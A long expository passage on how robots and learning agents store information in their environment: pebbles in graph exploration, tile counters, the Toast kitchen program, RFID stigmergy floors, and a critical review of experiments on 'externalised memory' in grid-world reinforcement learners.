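The reason is that the robot has to walk to read what it has stored, and it needs memory to find its way. The bound holds however long the robot walks. The rooms look the same, so the robot can tell a pebble in room 700 from one in room 701 only by keeping track of its route. In a building with 1,024 rooms, four pebbles can store 40 bits. But a robot that can keep track of a walk through only eight rooms gets 3 bits from each pebble, or 12 in total.

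This problem doesn't arise in the grid maze. The robot can follow the edge of an obstacle without counting its steps, so it can find pebble B and move it one square further whether the ring has 20 squares or 20,000. Because the compass and the walls let the robot use a pebble's position, two pebbles can be enough for a maze of any size.

A robot also cannot gradually trade internal memory for pebbles. With on the order of $\log n$ bits of internal memory, it needs no pebbles. But if its memory grows only as the square root of $\log n$, it needs on the order of $\log \log n$ pebbles, just like a robot with a fixed number of states. Similarly, *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs* (2009) describes a single pebble as not much help. It contrasts this with two bits of advice placed in every room beforehand, which allow a constant-memory robot to explore any graph.

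### Telling identical places apart

Pebbles can also help a robot that has plenty of internal memory. For example, a robot might be in a ring of identical rooms, each with a clockwise door and an anticlockwise door. Without a pebble, it makes the same observations in a ring of three rooms as in a ring of 3,000, so it could remember every observation and still not know how many rooms there are. But if it drops a pebble and walks clockwise until it finds the pebble again, it can work out the number of rooms by counting each one it enters.

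The pebble here is external memory, but it helps by letting the robot tell a room it has visited from one it has not. The robot keeps the count internally and already had enough memory for it. To test whether a pebble is making up for missing storage, we can imagine a robot with unlimited internal memory and no pebble. That robot could eventually visit every room in any of the graphs above, so the pebbles there were making up for missing storage, but it still could not count the rooms in the ring.

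The pebbles in Disser and colleagues' method hold the robot's data and also let it test whether a room is new, so it can tell when it has seen the whole graph. Reingold's method can stop only if the robot knows $n$ in advance. One pebble makes stopping possible, but *Space Lower Bounds for Graph Exploration via Reduced Automata* proves that the robot still needs on the order of $\log n$ bits of internal memory to explore and then stop.

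In *The Power of a Pebble* (2002), Bender, Fernández and colleagues study a robot that must map a graph with one-way corridors. Without a pebble, the robot cannot tell whether the graph has one vertex or many. They compare the task to the "twisty little passageways, all alike" of the 1970s computer game *Colossal Cave Adventure*, where players could tell the rooms apart by dropping things in them.

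The robot can easily lose its pebble in one-way corridors because it can't turn round and fetch it. Before putting the pebble down, the robot needs to know a route back to the same room, but to find such a route, it needs to put the pebble down and see whether it comes across it again. The robot can solve this problem if it knows an upper limit on the number of rooms. After going through door 1 that many times, it must be going round a loop, so it can drop the pebble and get back to it by continuing through door 1. Bender and colleagues show that, with such a limit, one pebble is enough to map the graph in a polynomial number of steps.

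Without such a limit, the robot needs on the order of $\log \log n$ pebbles. Disser and colleagues' robot needs the same number because its memory is limited, whereas the map-making robot needs them because its time is limited. With exponential time, the map-making robot could manage with one pebble. Pebbles are also a poor replacement for internal memory in one-way graphs. Fraigniaud and Ilcinkas proved that a robot may need on the order of $n \log d$ internal bits, where $d$ is the largest number of exits from a room, even if the number of pebbles grows in proportion to the number of rooms. For 1,024 rooms with two exits each, that is on the order of a thousand bits.

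### Writing numbers in tiles

*CADbots* (Fekete, Gmyr and colleagues, 2018) describes a finite-state robot with an unlimited supply of tiles to use as markers. The robot moves on an endless grid where each square is either empty or holds a tile. At each step it looks at the square it is on, adds or removes a tile if its rules call for it, and moves one square. A robot that keeps to a single row is a Turing machine with two symbols, so it can compute anything a Turing machine can. The interesting question is how it does practical jobs.

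One job is to count the tiles in a shape. The robot builds a binary number out of tiles, on a base line of one tile per digit. A tile above the base line stands for 1, and a gap stands for 0. To add one, the robot starts at the last digit and removes the upper tiles until it comes to a gap, which it fills. A count of up to 64 takes seven digits and at most 14 tiles, whereas a pile of stones would need 64.

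The robot also has to keep track of which tiles it has counted. It moves each tile down two squares as it counts it, so the shape shows how far it has got. It keeps the counter's last digit level with the row it is working on, so it can always find its way between the digit and the row.

The robot must also tell its own additions from the shape, so it first surrounds the shape with a zigzag border in which some tiles meet only at their corners, a pattern the shapes never contain. In a later version of the problem, where the tiles must stay connected, *Connected Assembly and Reconfiguration by Finite Automata* (2019) uses two robots to build the border. One robot is enough if the shape has no holes, because it can then distinguish the border from the shape.

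Once the border is in place, a square of 1,000 by 1,000 tiles needs a counter of only 20 digits. Without constant factors, Fekete and colleagues' formula for the time gives about 20,000 steps for moving the counter from row to row and a billion for walking between the tiles and the counter.

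## A kitchen robot that keeps track of its task through the objects it handles

Pebbles are useful to a robot only as markers, but a cook often needs no markers because the food shows how far the cooking has got. Anyone who comes back to a bowl of beaten eggs can see that the next step is to heat them. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, worked out when an agent can run a whole kitchen this way. Their example is Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen with eggs, pans, a toaster and customers who order breakfast.

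### Lifeworlds, materials and tools

A lifeworld is an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, because they use a cupboard or a ball of yarn differently. Customs leave people with much less to remember. For example, shoppers don't have to learn where each shop keeps its butter, because every shop has a dairy section they can see from a distance.

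Lifeworlds also contain what Agre and Horswill call externalized state, meaning differences that an agent can make in things at will and that matter to its task. For example, a cook does not need to remember whether it has broken the eggs if it can easily see that it has, something draws its attention to them at the right time, and it understands what broken eggs mean for the recipe. The plant robot noticed its cup at the right time only because the cup stood beside the plant.

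To make this precise, Agre and Horswill describe an environment as a set of conditions and a set of actions, each of which turns one condition into another. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every condition. Two kinds of object make Toast's policy simple:

- **Materials** end up as food. Each goes through a fixed sequence of states, and only one action moves it forward. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and then to burnt if the cook keeps heating it.
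- **Tools**, such as whisks and knives, do not end up as food. The cook can always return a tool to its ready state without changing anything else, usually by washing it. Any action that uses a tool requires it to be ready.

A cook with one unfinished egg has no real decision to make, because only one action gets the egg closer to done. At each tick of the simulator's clock, Toast picks a material that is already cooking and looks up the next action for it. If the tools for that action are ready, Toast performs it. Otherwise, it resets one of the tools.

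### One scrambled egg

Suppose the cook has taken an egg out for a customer, the pan is clean, and the whisk is dirty.

| What the cook sees | Rule it looks up | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| fresh egg, clean pan | break a fresh egg into a clean pan | breaks the egg |
| broken egg, dirty whisk | beat a broken egg with a clean whisk | washes the whisk |
| broken egg, clean whisk | beat a broken egg with a clean whisk | beats the egg |
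| beaten egg in the pan | heat a beaten egg | heats the egg |
| cooked egg | leave a cooked egg alone | nothing |

The rules stay inside the cook, but they are the same for every egg and carry no information about this one. Between steps, the cook stores nothing about what it has done. If someone calls it away after it has washed the whisk, it will return to a broken egg and a clean whisk, and beat the egg. It will have no record of washing the whisk, but it doesn't need one to choose the right next step.

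This also makes it easy to switch between dishes. In a sample run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and set the table. It put bread in the toaster while butter melted in the pan, and put a knife on the table while the bread toasted. Later it put flour, sugar and baking powder in a bowl, stopped to fold the omelette, and went back to the bowl to add milk. It could tell from the state of the batter that milk came next, without keeping a record of its place in a plan.

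Agre and Horswill call the algorithm stateless, because the cook stores no plans or models. But Toast also has to keep track of a changing set of unfinished orders, and an egg on the counter does not show who wants it or how they want it cooked. A real cook might pin up the order slips, which would put this information outside the cook too.

### One cook with different conventions

A real kitchen has many eggs, and a cook that leaves one to make toast must be able to find it again. Agre and Horswill call the choice of particular objects a binding. For example, a binding might match "the egg" in the rules to egg 7 and "the whisk" to whisk 2. If $e$ is the condition of the whole kitchen, let $b(e)$ be the condition of the chosen objects alone. The binding works if every action $a$ in an imaginary kitchen with only one egg has a counterpart $a'$ in the real kitchen, such that

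$$b(a'(e)) = a(b(e))$$

If the cook beats egg 7, that egg ends up just as it would if it were the only egg in the kitchen. The cook can ignore the other eggs, so rules for one egg will work for any of them.

A cook could store internally which objects it was using for each dish, but it would need more memory for each dish under way. With a dozen eggs, it would need about 3.6 bits to store which egg it was using for one dish, and about 7 bits for two. Toast uses conventions about the objects instead. In the original version, an egg belonged to a task once it was no longer fresh. (The paper's formula picks out an unbroken egg, apparently by mistake.) In a later version, idle eggs stayed in the refrigerator and an egg belonged to a task if it was on the counter or in the pan, so the cook could work on any egg it saw there.

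With two workspaces, the cook can make two egg dishes by working on whichever egg is in front of it and turning round from time to time. Agre and Horswill prove that this works if the cook never permanently stops working or turning round.

The versions also handle tools differently. One cook washes a whisk when it needs a clean one, while another picks up a different whisk. The second cook needs no rule for washing whisks, but it needs an endless supply of clean ones.

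These programs have very different control structures, but Agre and Horswill's main result is that they all implement the same one. Each combines it with a different convention for recording the state of the task in the positions or states of objects. In the notation of the loop between agent and environment, the cook's action is

$$a_t = A_b\big(p(b(e_t))\big) \qquad \text{where } b = M(e_t)$$

Here $M$ chooses the objects by looking at the kitchen, $p$ is the table of rules for a kitchen with one egg, and $A_b$ carries out the action on the chosen objects. Changing the convention changes $M$ but not $p$. The conventions can be combined with either way of handling tools, and Agre and Horswill show that every way of reducing the real kitchen to the imaginary one gives a correct version of Toast. The agent's internal state, $s_t$, does not appear in the formula.

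### Judging memory from the controller

An engineer who read only the controller's program could easily misjudge what the cook keeps track of. With two workspaces, the program amounts to "cook the egg in front of you, and sometimes turn round". It contains no reference to two orders, yet the cook keeps track of both. The program for washing whisks looks more complicated than the one for picking up clean ones, but a cook running it does not keep track of anything more about the eggs.

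The engineer would also need to know how people use the kitchen. "Cook any egg you see" works if eggs that aren't needed yet are in the refrigerator. If someone leaves two dozen on the counter, the same program will cook them all. The controller stores nothing about the eggs, but that alone doesn't determine how much effective memory the cook has.

Watching the cook in an undisturbed kitchen would not reveal whether it relies on an internal list of eggs. Agre and Horswill's policy describes what an agent does in each condition but not the mechanism, so a cook with a list could behave in exactly the same way. To tell the difference, the engineer could replace a broken egg with a fresh one while the cook is looking away. Toast would break the new egg, while a cook that relied on its list would try to beat the egg in its shell.

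Even whether the cook is "stateless" depends on what we count as part of the agent. People can recognise only what they are looking at, so Agre and Horswill include the direction of gaze in the state of the cook's world. With two workspaces, the direction the cook faces stores one bit, which determines which egg it works on next. This bit is external if the agent is only the controller, but internal if the agent is the robot's whole body.

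### A floor that stores a map

Toast's kitchen is simulated, and its objects have uses besides storing information. Johansson and Saffiotti (2009), in *Navigating by stigmergy*, gave a physical robot a floor built to store information. Stigmergy is when traces left in the environment by earlier behaviour guide later behaviour, as when ants follow a scent trail. The floor had a hexagonal grid of radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags beneath it. These are small chips, like those in access cards, that a robot can read and write as it drives over them.

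The robot writes a value on each tag, and together the values become a map of distances to a goal. In one simple method, the robot writes 0 at the goal and then wanders, adding one to an internal count whenever it moves to a neighbouring tag. If the tag is blank or has a higher number than the count, the robot writes the count on it. If the tag has a lower number, the robot changes its count to match. For example, a tag that the robot first reaches by a detour of nine steps gets a 9, which changes to 4 if the robot later arrives by a route of four steps. The numbers only go down, and never below the true distance, so they eventually become correct if the robot keeps moving between all the neighbouring tags.

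A robot can reach the goal just by moving to tags with lower and lower numbers. It does not need an internal map or knowledge of its location. Johansson and Saffiotti proved that their map-building method converges, and tested it with a small robot in a home. Other robots can use the same map or improve it.

Khaliq, Di Rocco and Saffiotti (2014), in *Stigmergic algorithms for multiple minimalistic robots on an RFID floor*, used several small ePuck robots on a floor with 1,500 tags. The robots built maps of shortest routes and of a sensed feature, and updated them as conditions changed. Under the simple rule above, each distance takes up to 11 bits, so a whole map of distances could take 16,500 bits, while each robot would need only 11 bits for its count. The team ran tens of hours of trials with real robots and thousands of simulations. The experiments included a search for a gas source and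 a test with a removable obstacle.

A robot can also use a map made by other robots. In *Stigmergy at work* (Khaliq and Saffiotti, 2015), ePucks wrote a separate map for each of several goals into tags in the floor of a real apartment. A mid-size robot and a larger domestic robot then reached those goals using only what they read from the tags. Khaliq's doctoral thesis, *From Ants to Service Robots*, adds maps that help robots avoid obstacles, and also deals with broken tags.

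Örebro University's *Robotics researchers inspired by the navigation skills of ants* reports some results from the thesis, which involved about 200 experiments. One robot drove a kilometre without a mistake. In other trials lasting several hours, a robot never bumped into a person who was also carrying an RFID sensor. These results are encouraging, but one faultless kilometre does not show how often the robot would fail or how a robot with an internal map would have done on the same route.

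The number on a tag can become outdated, because it describes a route across the room and stays the same when someone puts a sofa in the way. The simple rule above could not correct it, because the distance has gone up and the rule only lowers numbers. The broken egg doesn't have this problem, because it is itself the thing the cook has to deal with.

### When looking is not enough

Toast copes well with some kinds of interference. If a helper beats the eggs while the cook is busy with the toast, the cook comes back, sees the beaten eggs and heats them. A cook following a stored plan might beat them again.

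Tidying is more of a problem. If the helper puts a bowl of broken eggs in the refrigerator, a cook that uses the workspace convention will treat them as idle. A cook that goes by whether eggs are broken can still recognise them if it looks in the refrigerator. Breaking an egg leaves a more durable record than moving it, because nobody can put the egg back together.

Agre and Horswill also consider a cook that always works on the leftmost unfinished egg. They prove that the cook will finish that egg, because nothing it does can make another unfinished egg appear further left. But a helper can put a fresh egg to the left of it. The cook then switches to the new egg while the one in the pan burns, and if the helper keeps adding eggs on the left, the cook may never finish any.

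People who share a kitchen avoid much of this through habits such as telling each other when they borrow things. Deliberate tampering is harder to guard against. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that their analysis assumes people use objects in customary ways, and that people often improvise, such as by prising open a lid with a spoon handle.

Even without a helper, the cook can run into trouble when two tasks need the same object. The proof that it can safely switch between tasks assumes that they use separate objects. A screwdriver is usually easy to share because it is free again as soon as the screw is in, but a bowl, a burner or a clamp can be in use for a long time. Suppose that two dishes each need two pans, and the kitchen has only two. If the cook starts both dishes, each will occupy one pan and wait for the other. The cook can see where everything is, but its rules give it no way to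 continue. It could have avoided this by looking ahead before it started the second dish, or by having a third pan. Agre and Horswill note that most kitchens solve the problem by having enough of these objects.

Other facts leave no visible trace. Toast's pancake batter has separate states for flour alone, for flour with sugar, and for all the dry ingredients. The simulator supplies these states as labels, but a camera above a real bowl would show white powder each time. If a real robot left the bowl to fold an omelette, it might not be able to tell whether it had added the baking powder. It could solve this with a convention, such as moving each packet to the other side of the counter after using it.

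Hospitals have a similar problem, because nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile. Staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. They also disinfect surfaces at regular intervals, whether or not they are dirty, so they don't need to know which ones are contaminated. This works because disinfecting something twice does no harm, whereas a robot cook that can't remember whether it has salted the soup could oversalt it by repeating the step.

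### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) made a stronger case for relying on perception rather than memory. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he argued that robots do not need the detailed symbolic models that most researchers were trying to build, because "the world is its own best model". It is always up to date and contains every detail, so the trick is "to sense it appropriately and often enough".

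His laboratory's robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its behaviour modules did not send each other messages. One module used a laser to find a can and lined the robot up with it. The modules for the arm monitored the wheels and started to move the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would take it without having planned to.

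Herbert's wheels stopping signalled the next step for its arm, just as a broken egg signals the next step for Toast. The kitchen examples support Brooks where the robot can sense the current state of things and that state determines what to do next. They also show how much depends on sensing the world "appropriately". The baking powder is in the bowl, but the camera cannot detect it. The cook can see accurately that two pans are occupied and still not know which dish it should have started first. It can tell which order an egg on the counter belongs to only if it has followed a convention about where to put eggs.

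Brooks did not rule out internal memory altogether. The historical article *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later remark that critics often took an earlier paper of his to advocate no representation at all. Another robot from his laboratory, Toto, built an internal map. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, one of its modules came to represent that place and linked to the modules for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from that place's module through the links and guided Toto there.

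Toto and the ePucks could both head for places beyond the range of their sensors. Toto carried its map with it, so it could do this in a building that nobody had prepared. The ePucks needed tags under the floor, but once they had written their maps, another robot could use those maps on its first visit.

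## Learning agents that use marks in their environment

Toast's programmers decided that an egg on the counter would mean unfinished work, and the ePucks' programmers decided what the number on a tag would mean. An agent might also learn such conventions itself through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. It then has to learn both when to make a mark and what to do when it sees one, and each skill is useful only in combination with the other.

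### Memory bits as actions

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gives a learning agent bits of storage that it can change only by acting and read only by observing. In the main example, a cart must drive from the unloading point at the left end of a short track to the loading point at the right end and back, and it gets a reward when it returns with a load. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, and the places between the two ends all look the same. A reactive policy picks an action from the current observation alone. If it is deterministic, it fails here because it always sends the cart the same way from the middle of the track.

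With one bit, the cart can see "middle, bit set" or "middle, bit clear". It also has two new actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. The following rules now work:

- At the unloading point, set the bit and go right.
- In the middle, go right if the bit is set and left if it is clear.
- At the loading point, clear the bit and go left.

The cart still responds only to what it observes now, but like the plant robot with its cup, it has changed what it will observe. Peshkin and colleagues point out that with enough bits, the best reactive policy for the enlarged task is also the best possible behaviour in the original task. Because remembering is now an action, the agent no longer needs a special method for learning what to remember.

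If changing a bit is a separate action, it takes the cart an extra step. If the cart can change its bits while it moves, it avoids that step but needs a separate action for every combination of move and bit settings. With two moves and ten bits, that makes 2,048 actions, compared with 22 if the cart sets and clears each bit separately. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions.

They drew the agent as a box containing the bits and a learner, so the memory was external to the learner but inside the agent. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, drew the same kind of bits as part of a "memory-augmented environment". The learner faces the same task in both drawings.

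Most methods for learning such a task estimate how much future reward to expect from each action after each observation. Q-learning, a standard method, updates each estimate using the estimates for the next observation. This can go wrong when one observation stands for several situations, as "middle of the track" does. Peshkin and colleagues therefore used two methods that look at how the whole trial turned out. SARSA(1) moves the estimate for every choice in the trial towards the reward that followed it. VAPS(1), which they adapted from work by Leemon Baird and Andrew Moore, weights each adjustment by

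$$T_{x,u} = \frac{N_{x,u} - E[N_{x,u}]}{c}$$

where $N_{x,u}$ is how often the agent took action $u$ on observing $x$, $E[N_{x,u}]$ is how often its policy would lead us to expect, and $c$ sets how randomly it acts. After a bad trial, the largest corrections go to the choices that were unusual for the agent.

They tried both methods on five small tasks that used at most one bit. Three were easy for both methods: a task that needs no memory, a maze with 11 locations but only six different observations, and a track with three places. On a track with five places, most runs reached the shortest possible trial of nine steps (eight moves and one change of the bit), though a few later got worse. The last task added a second loading point, where the cart was punished for loading. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA(1) did not, because after one wrong turn it lowered the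 value of every choice in the trial, including the good ones.

### Recording things that never happened

One bit of memory on a five-place track is a modest start, and later researchers had trouble going further. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls the agent down, so that nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. Pressing a button turns the force off. One bit is enough to remember having pressed the button, but the agent didn't reliably learn to use that bit with either of the two standard learning methods they tried.

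Such bits cause problems because each one doubles the number of combined actions, and because the agent can write anything at any time. A plant robot that was still learning could turn the cup over without watering the plant, and would then drive past the dry plant as if it had watered it. If the agent in the cookie task records too early that it has pressed the button, it seems to have moved to a much better situation, although only the bit has changed.

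Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore restricted what the agent could write. Their agent has a buffer of fixed size, and at each step it decides only whether to save the current observation, which pushes out the oldest entry. In another version, it saves its current action as well. This prevents the agent from recording something that never happened, though it can still fail to record something important. Agents with six-entry buffers solved corridor tasks on which a network with internal memory did no better than chance. On two grid tasks designed to test memory, agents with three-entry buffers learned good policies in every run, while about half the runs with the internal-memory network ended with poor results.

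Even true records can mislead a learner. Suppose an agent must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1, and it sees only a slot showing the last action it saved. It learns to do action 3 when the slot shows 2. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, Q-learning gives a value of 0.9 to any action that puts a 2 in the slot, even at the start. The correct first action gets only 0.81 because it is one step further from the reward. The agent therefore starts with action 2 and earns nothing. When Toro Icarte and colleagues ran Q-learning on this task, it kept switching between the best policy and one that earns nothing. Bits that the agent can write freely create more of these false shortcuts. Larger buffers and methods that look further ahead reduce the problem, but Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that even a memory large enough for the best policy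 does not guarantee that an agent will learn it.

Other researchers also found that restricting the memory helps. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, retested VAPS(1), which learned the cart task with one bit and a branching maze with two, but failed with three bits in a maze where moves sometimes took the agent in an unintended direction. Demir's own agent chose whether to save each observation and got extra reward for keeping rare ones, such as corners and junctions. It learned all three tasks, and on the cart's track it changed its memory only at the two ends.

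*How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (Geiger, Eloy and Wyart, 2021) studies an agent that chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. Agents with freely writable memory learned poorly from random starting policies. Agents that saw only a fixed record of their last few plays and results did better, although this memory is less flexible.

The agent can also use its own plays as marks. If the record covers four plays, the agent usually repeats what it played four plays ago, so a pattern such as AAAB keeps repeating. The pattern indicates how strongly past results favour machine A, on a five-point scale from AAAA to BBBB. The agent moves one step along the scale only after four results that all point the same way, so the pattern preserves information about plays that are no longer in the record. If the machines pay out 55% and 45% of the time,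 Geiger and colleagues' formula implies that an agent with this policy can choose the worse machine on only about 4% of plays in the long run.

### What a folded page reveals

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the agent something that was meant to be a memory. Martin and colleagues study agents that have no special memory to write to and simply see what is in front of them. They call an observation $o$ an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if an agent can observe $o$ only after it has observed $o'$:

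$$O_t = o \quad\Rightarrow\quad O_{t'} = o' \text{ for some } t' < t$$

In their example, a reader called Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she comes back. At any moment she observes a folded page, an unfolded page or something unrelated. Whenever she sees a folded page, she has seen an unfolded one earlier, so the folded page is an artifact of the unfolded one. The example treats all pages alike, so it leaves out the fold's purpose of showing where she stopped.

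By this definition, the plant robot's upside-down cup is an artifact of the upright cup, as long as nobody else turns cups over. If a colleague turns over even one cup in a thousand, the upside-down cup no longer guarantees anything and stops being an artifact. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will see this requirement of certainty as a limitation, and they leave open what they could prove about less reliable marks.

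The definition is also very broad because it doesn't require anyone to have made a mark. If a robot starts work in the hall and can reach the kitchen only through the hall, the sight of the kitchen is an artifact of the sight of the hall.

Their main theoretical result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns an agent's history $H$, a list of its observations and actions. If $H$ has $m$ observations and includes an artifact, there is a shorter history $H'$ with $m-1$ observations that reveals just as much about the next observation:

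$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. To get $H'$, we remove the earlier observation $o'$, which the agent made $k$ steps before the artifact. The chain rule of information theory then gives

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The last term is the information that the removed observation could add to the rest of the history. It is zero because the artifact, which is still in $H'$, already reveals that observation. In Alice's case, a folded page at step 5 reveals that she saw an unfolded page at step 2, so her history can leave out step 2. If there are several artifacts and each reveals a different observation, several observations can be removed.

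The proof in the supplement assumes that the artifact also reveals *when* the earlier observation occurred ($k$ steps before), but the definition guarantees only that it occurred at some point. Suppose Alice can leave her book for any length of time, and the library always recalls it 30 days after she last saw an unfolded page. She needs that date to predict the recall, but the fold doesn't show it.

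We can repair the theorem because $H'$ still lists every action. Two actions with no observation between them show where the gap is, and we can fill it with $o'$. But the date is then in the list, not in the folded page, so an agent that relied on the page would still have to store the date some other way. In May 2026, Martin and colleagues presented a revised definition that adds a condition on the steps between the two observations but also lets the interval vary.

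The theorem is about the number of observations in a history, not the number of bits needed to store them. If the rest of the history already determines an observation, removing that observation saves no bits in a perfectly compressed copy. The experiments measure how many adjustable weights an agent needs, and the theorem implies nothing about that number.

### Paths across a grid

The experiments rest on the idea that if an agent needs more internal capacity to do equally well without the artifacts, the environment must have been substituting for some of that capacity.

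Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a goal on a grid of 13 × 13 cells. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then returns to the start. Each cell has its own faint 8 × 8 pixel pattern of dots, and the full view of 24 × 24 pixels covers the agent's cell and its eight neighbours. The agents choose each move using only the current view. In the control setting, they see only the dots. In other settings, the grid also contains a path or geometric shapes.

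Most of the evidence comes from linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels. The linear agents had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights for each of the four moves. Martin and colleagues also trained small deep Q-networks, which estimate the same values with a neural network. These networks had two or three layers, with between 4 and 32 units per layer. For each size of agent, they found the best learning rate and then ran 30 new trials with different random starting weights.

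Each visit to the goal earns one point, so the total reward is the number of visits during training. The linear agents' averages were:

| Marks in the grid | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| path 8 steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
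| random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| the agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. The other marks helped less consistently. Agents with 16 weights did slightly worse with the random path than with no path. The misleading path, which heads for the goal and then turns away, helped the largest agents most.

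Martin and colleagues count memory as externalised when a smaller agent with marks does at least as well as a larger one without them. With marks other than the shortest path, linear agents met this test in three cases with the longer path, two each with the misleading and random paths, and one with the landmarks. Deep networks met it in two cases each with the longer path and the landmarks, one with the random path and none with the misleading path. Martin and colleagues argue that the agents must be doing more than following lines, since a random path or a scattering of shapes doesn't lead to the goal.

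They also use the test to measure how much memory an agent externalises. Because an agent with 16 weights and the shortest path outperformed one with 64 weights and no path, they put the amount at no more than 48 weights per move. But 48 is closer to a minimum than a maximum, because an agent without the path would need well over 64 weights to match the 16-weight agent's score of 6,467. Linear interpolation between the scores for 64 and 256 weights suggests it would need about 240, which would make the path worth about 225 weights.

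### Memory, hints and eyesight

The cart needs its bit because different situations look the same to it. In the grid, every cell looks distinct to an agent with the full view, so the agent can find the goal without remembering anything about the current trip, provided it has learned which way to go from each cell. A small agent is short of weights for storing what it has learned. Martin and colleagues agree, saying that they are studying procedural memory, or habit, and that artifacts reduce how much of it an agent needs.

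But the fixed paths work like signposts and record nothing about the agent's own past. They also don't add artifacts under the formal definition. Drawing a path changes how the cells look, but not the order in which an agent can visit them. As long as every cell still looks different from the others, an agent can infer as much about earlier views from each view as it could before.

The control grid also contains artifacts. Every trip begins in the same cell, so any other view guarantees that the agent has already seen the starting one. The formal definition of externalised memory requires a different control, an "artifactless copy" that has the same observations but enough randomness that none of them guarantees an earlier one. Martin and colleagues prove that such a copy always exists, but the randomness in it can be as small as we like. A mark that is right 999 times in 1,000 could therefore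 remain in a copy that counts as artifactless.

In the May 2026 presentation, Martin and colleagues argue that achieving a goal requires a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. They conclude that if an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest.

The first premise is doubtful, because a path may reduce the capacity the task requires. A car uses less fuel on a smooth road, but the road doesn't contain the fuel saved. Likewise, if every cell had an arrow pointing to the goal, tiny agents would easily pass the test, and most people would say that the arrows gave them directions.

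Martin and colleagues offer a partial reply: another agent could have left paths like these, much as the ePucks left maps for larger robots, and the path would then be a record of that agent's past. They also argue that their marks meet criteria that philosophers have applied to the trails of slime mould, although they concede that the criteria may need refining because the paths cannot change.

Another difficulty is that the smallest linear agents see less as well as having less memory. These agents have one weight per pixel, so Martin and colleagues reduced their capacity by cropping their view. An agent with 576 weights sees nine cells, one with 64 sees only its own cell, and one with 16 sees only the middle quarter of its cell. About 10% of the pixels are black, so in roughly 30 of the 169 cells the smallest agent would see no black pixels, and those cells would look identical.

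A path three pixels wide runs straight through this tiny view. On an open grid, a shortest path never needs more than two directions, so an agent can learn a rule like "go right on a horizontal line and up on a vertical one". A path that is eight steps longer has to double back somewhere, so the agent must move in opposite directions at places where the line looks the same. This may be why agents with 16 weights scored 6,467 with the shortest path but only 553 with the longer one.

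The deep networks are a better test here because they all see the full view, and the effect is much smaller for them. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer scored 4,313 with the shortest path, while one with 32 units per layer scored 4,179 with no path. That difference is smaller than its standard error. Researchers could separate the effects of memory and field of view in the linear agents by giving them all the full view and making groups of pixels share a weight.

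### A trail the agent makes itself

The marks come from the agent's own behaviour in only one of the experiments. The agent leaves a thin, patchy trail as it moves from cell to cell, and the environment keeps erasing pixels at random. With the published settings, a pixel of the trail lasts about 144 steps on average, so the trail contains information about the agent's past. Martin and colleagues used only linear agents in this experiment, because a standard deep Q-network, which trains on stored views from earlier in the run, failed to learn a good policy while the trail kept changing.

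Agents with a trail scored higher on average than agents without one at every size, but they passed the test only at 256 weights. How much this shows depends on how we state the test, and the paper states it in two ways. Let $C$ and $P$ be the capacity and performance of the agent with artifacts, and $C'$ and $P'$ those of an agent without them:

$$\text{Definition: } P' < P \text{ whenever } C' \le C \qquad\qquad \text{Experiments: } P \ge P' \text{ and } C < C'$$

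The definition requires the agent to do better than every agent of its own size or smaller that has no artifacts, but the experiments compare it with larger agents. The paper also gives $C' - C$ as an upper bound on externalised memory. This makes sense for the experiments, but under the definition the difference is never more than zero. In their later presentation, Martin and colleagues offered "a better definition" that combines the two conditions.

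An agent can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other if a larger agent does worse than a smaller one. Agents with 400 weights and no trail averaged 6,434, less than the 6,842 for agents with 256. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it makes the 400-weight agents unusually easy to beat. The agent with a trail and 256 weights scored 7,599, and it passes only when compared with those 400-weight agents. It scored lower than the agents with 576 weights and no trail. It beat agents of its own size by about 760, or 1.4 standard errors, which would not be significant at the 5% level that Martin and colleagues use.

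If the scores without a trail had risen steadily from 256 weights to 576, the score at 400 would have been about 7,270, and the trail's advantage would have been less than one standard error. There are also ten pairs of a smaller agent with a trail and a larger one without, so one pair could easily pass by luck. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence at 400 weights, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because the only larger agents without a trail scored higher than the 400-weight agents with one.

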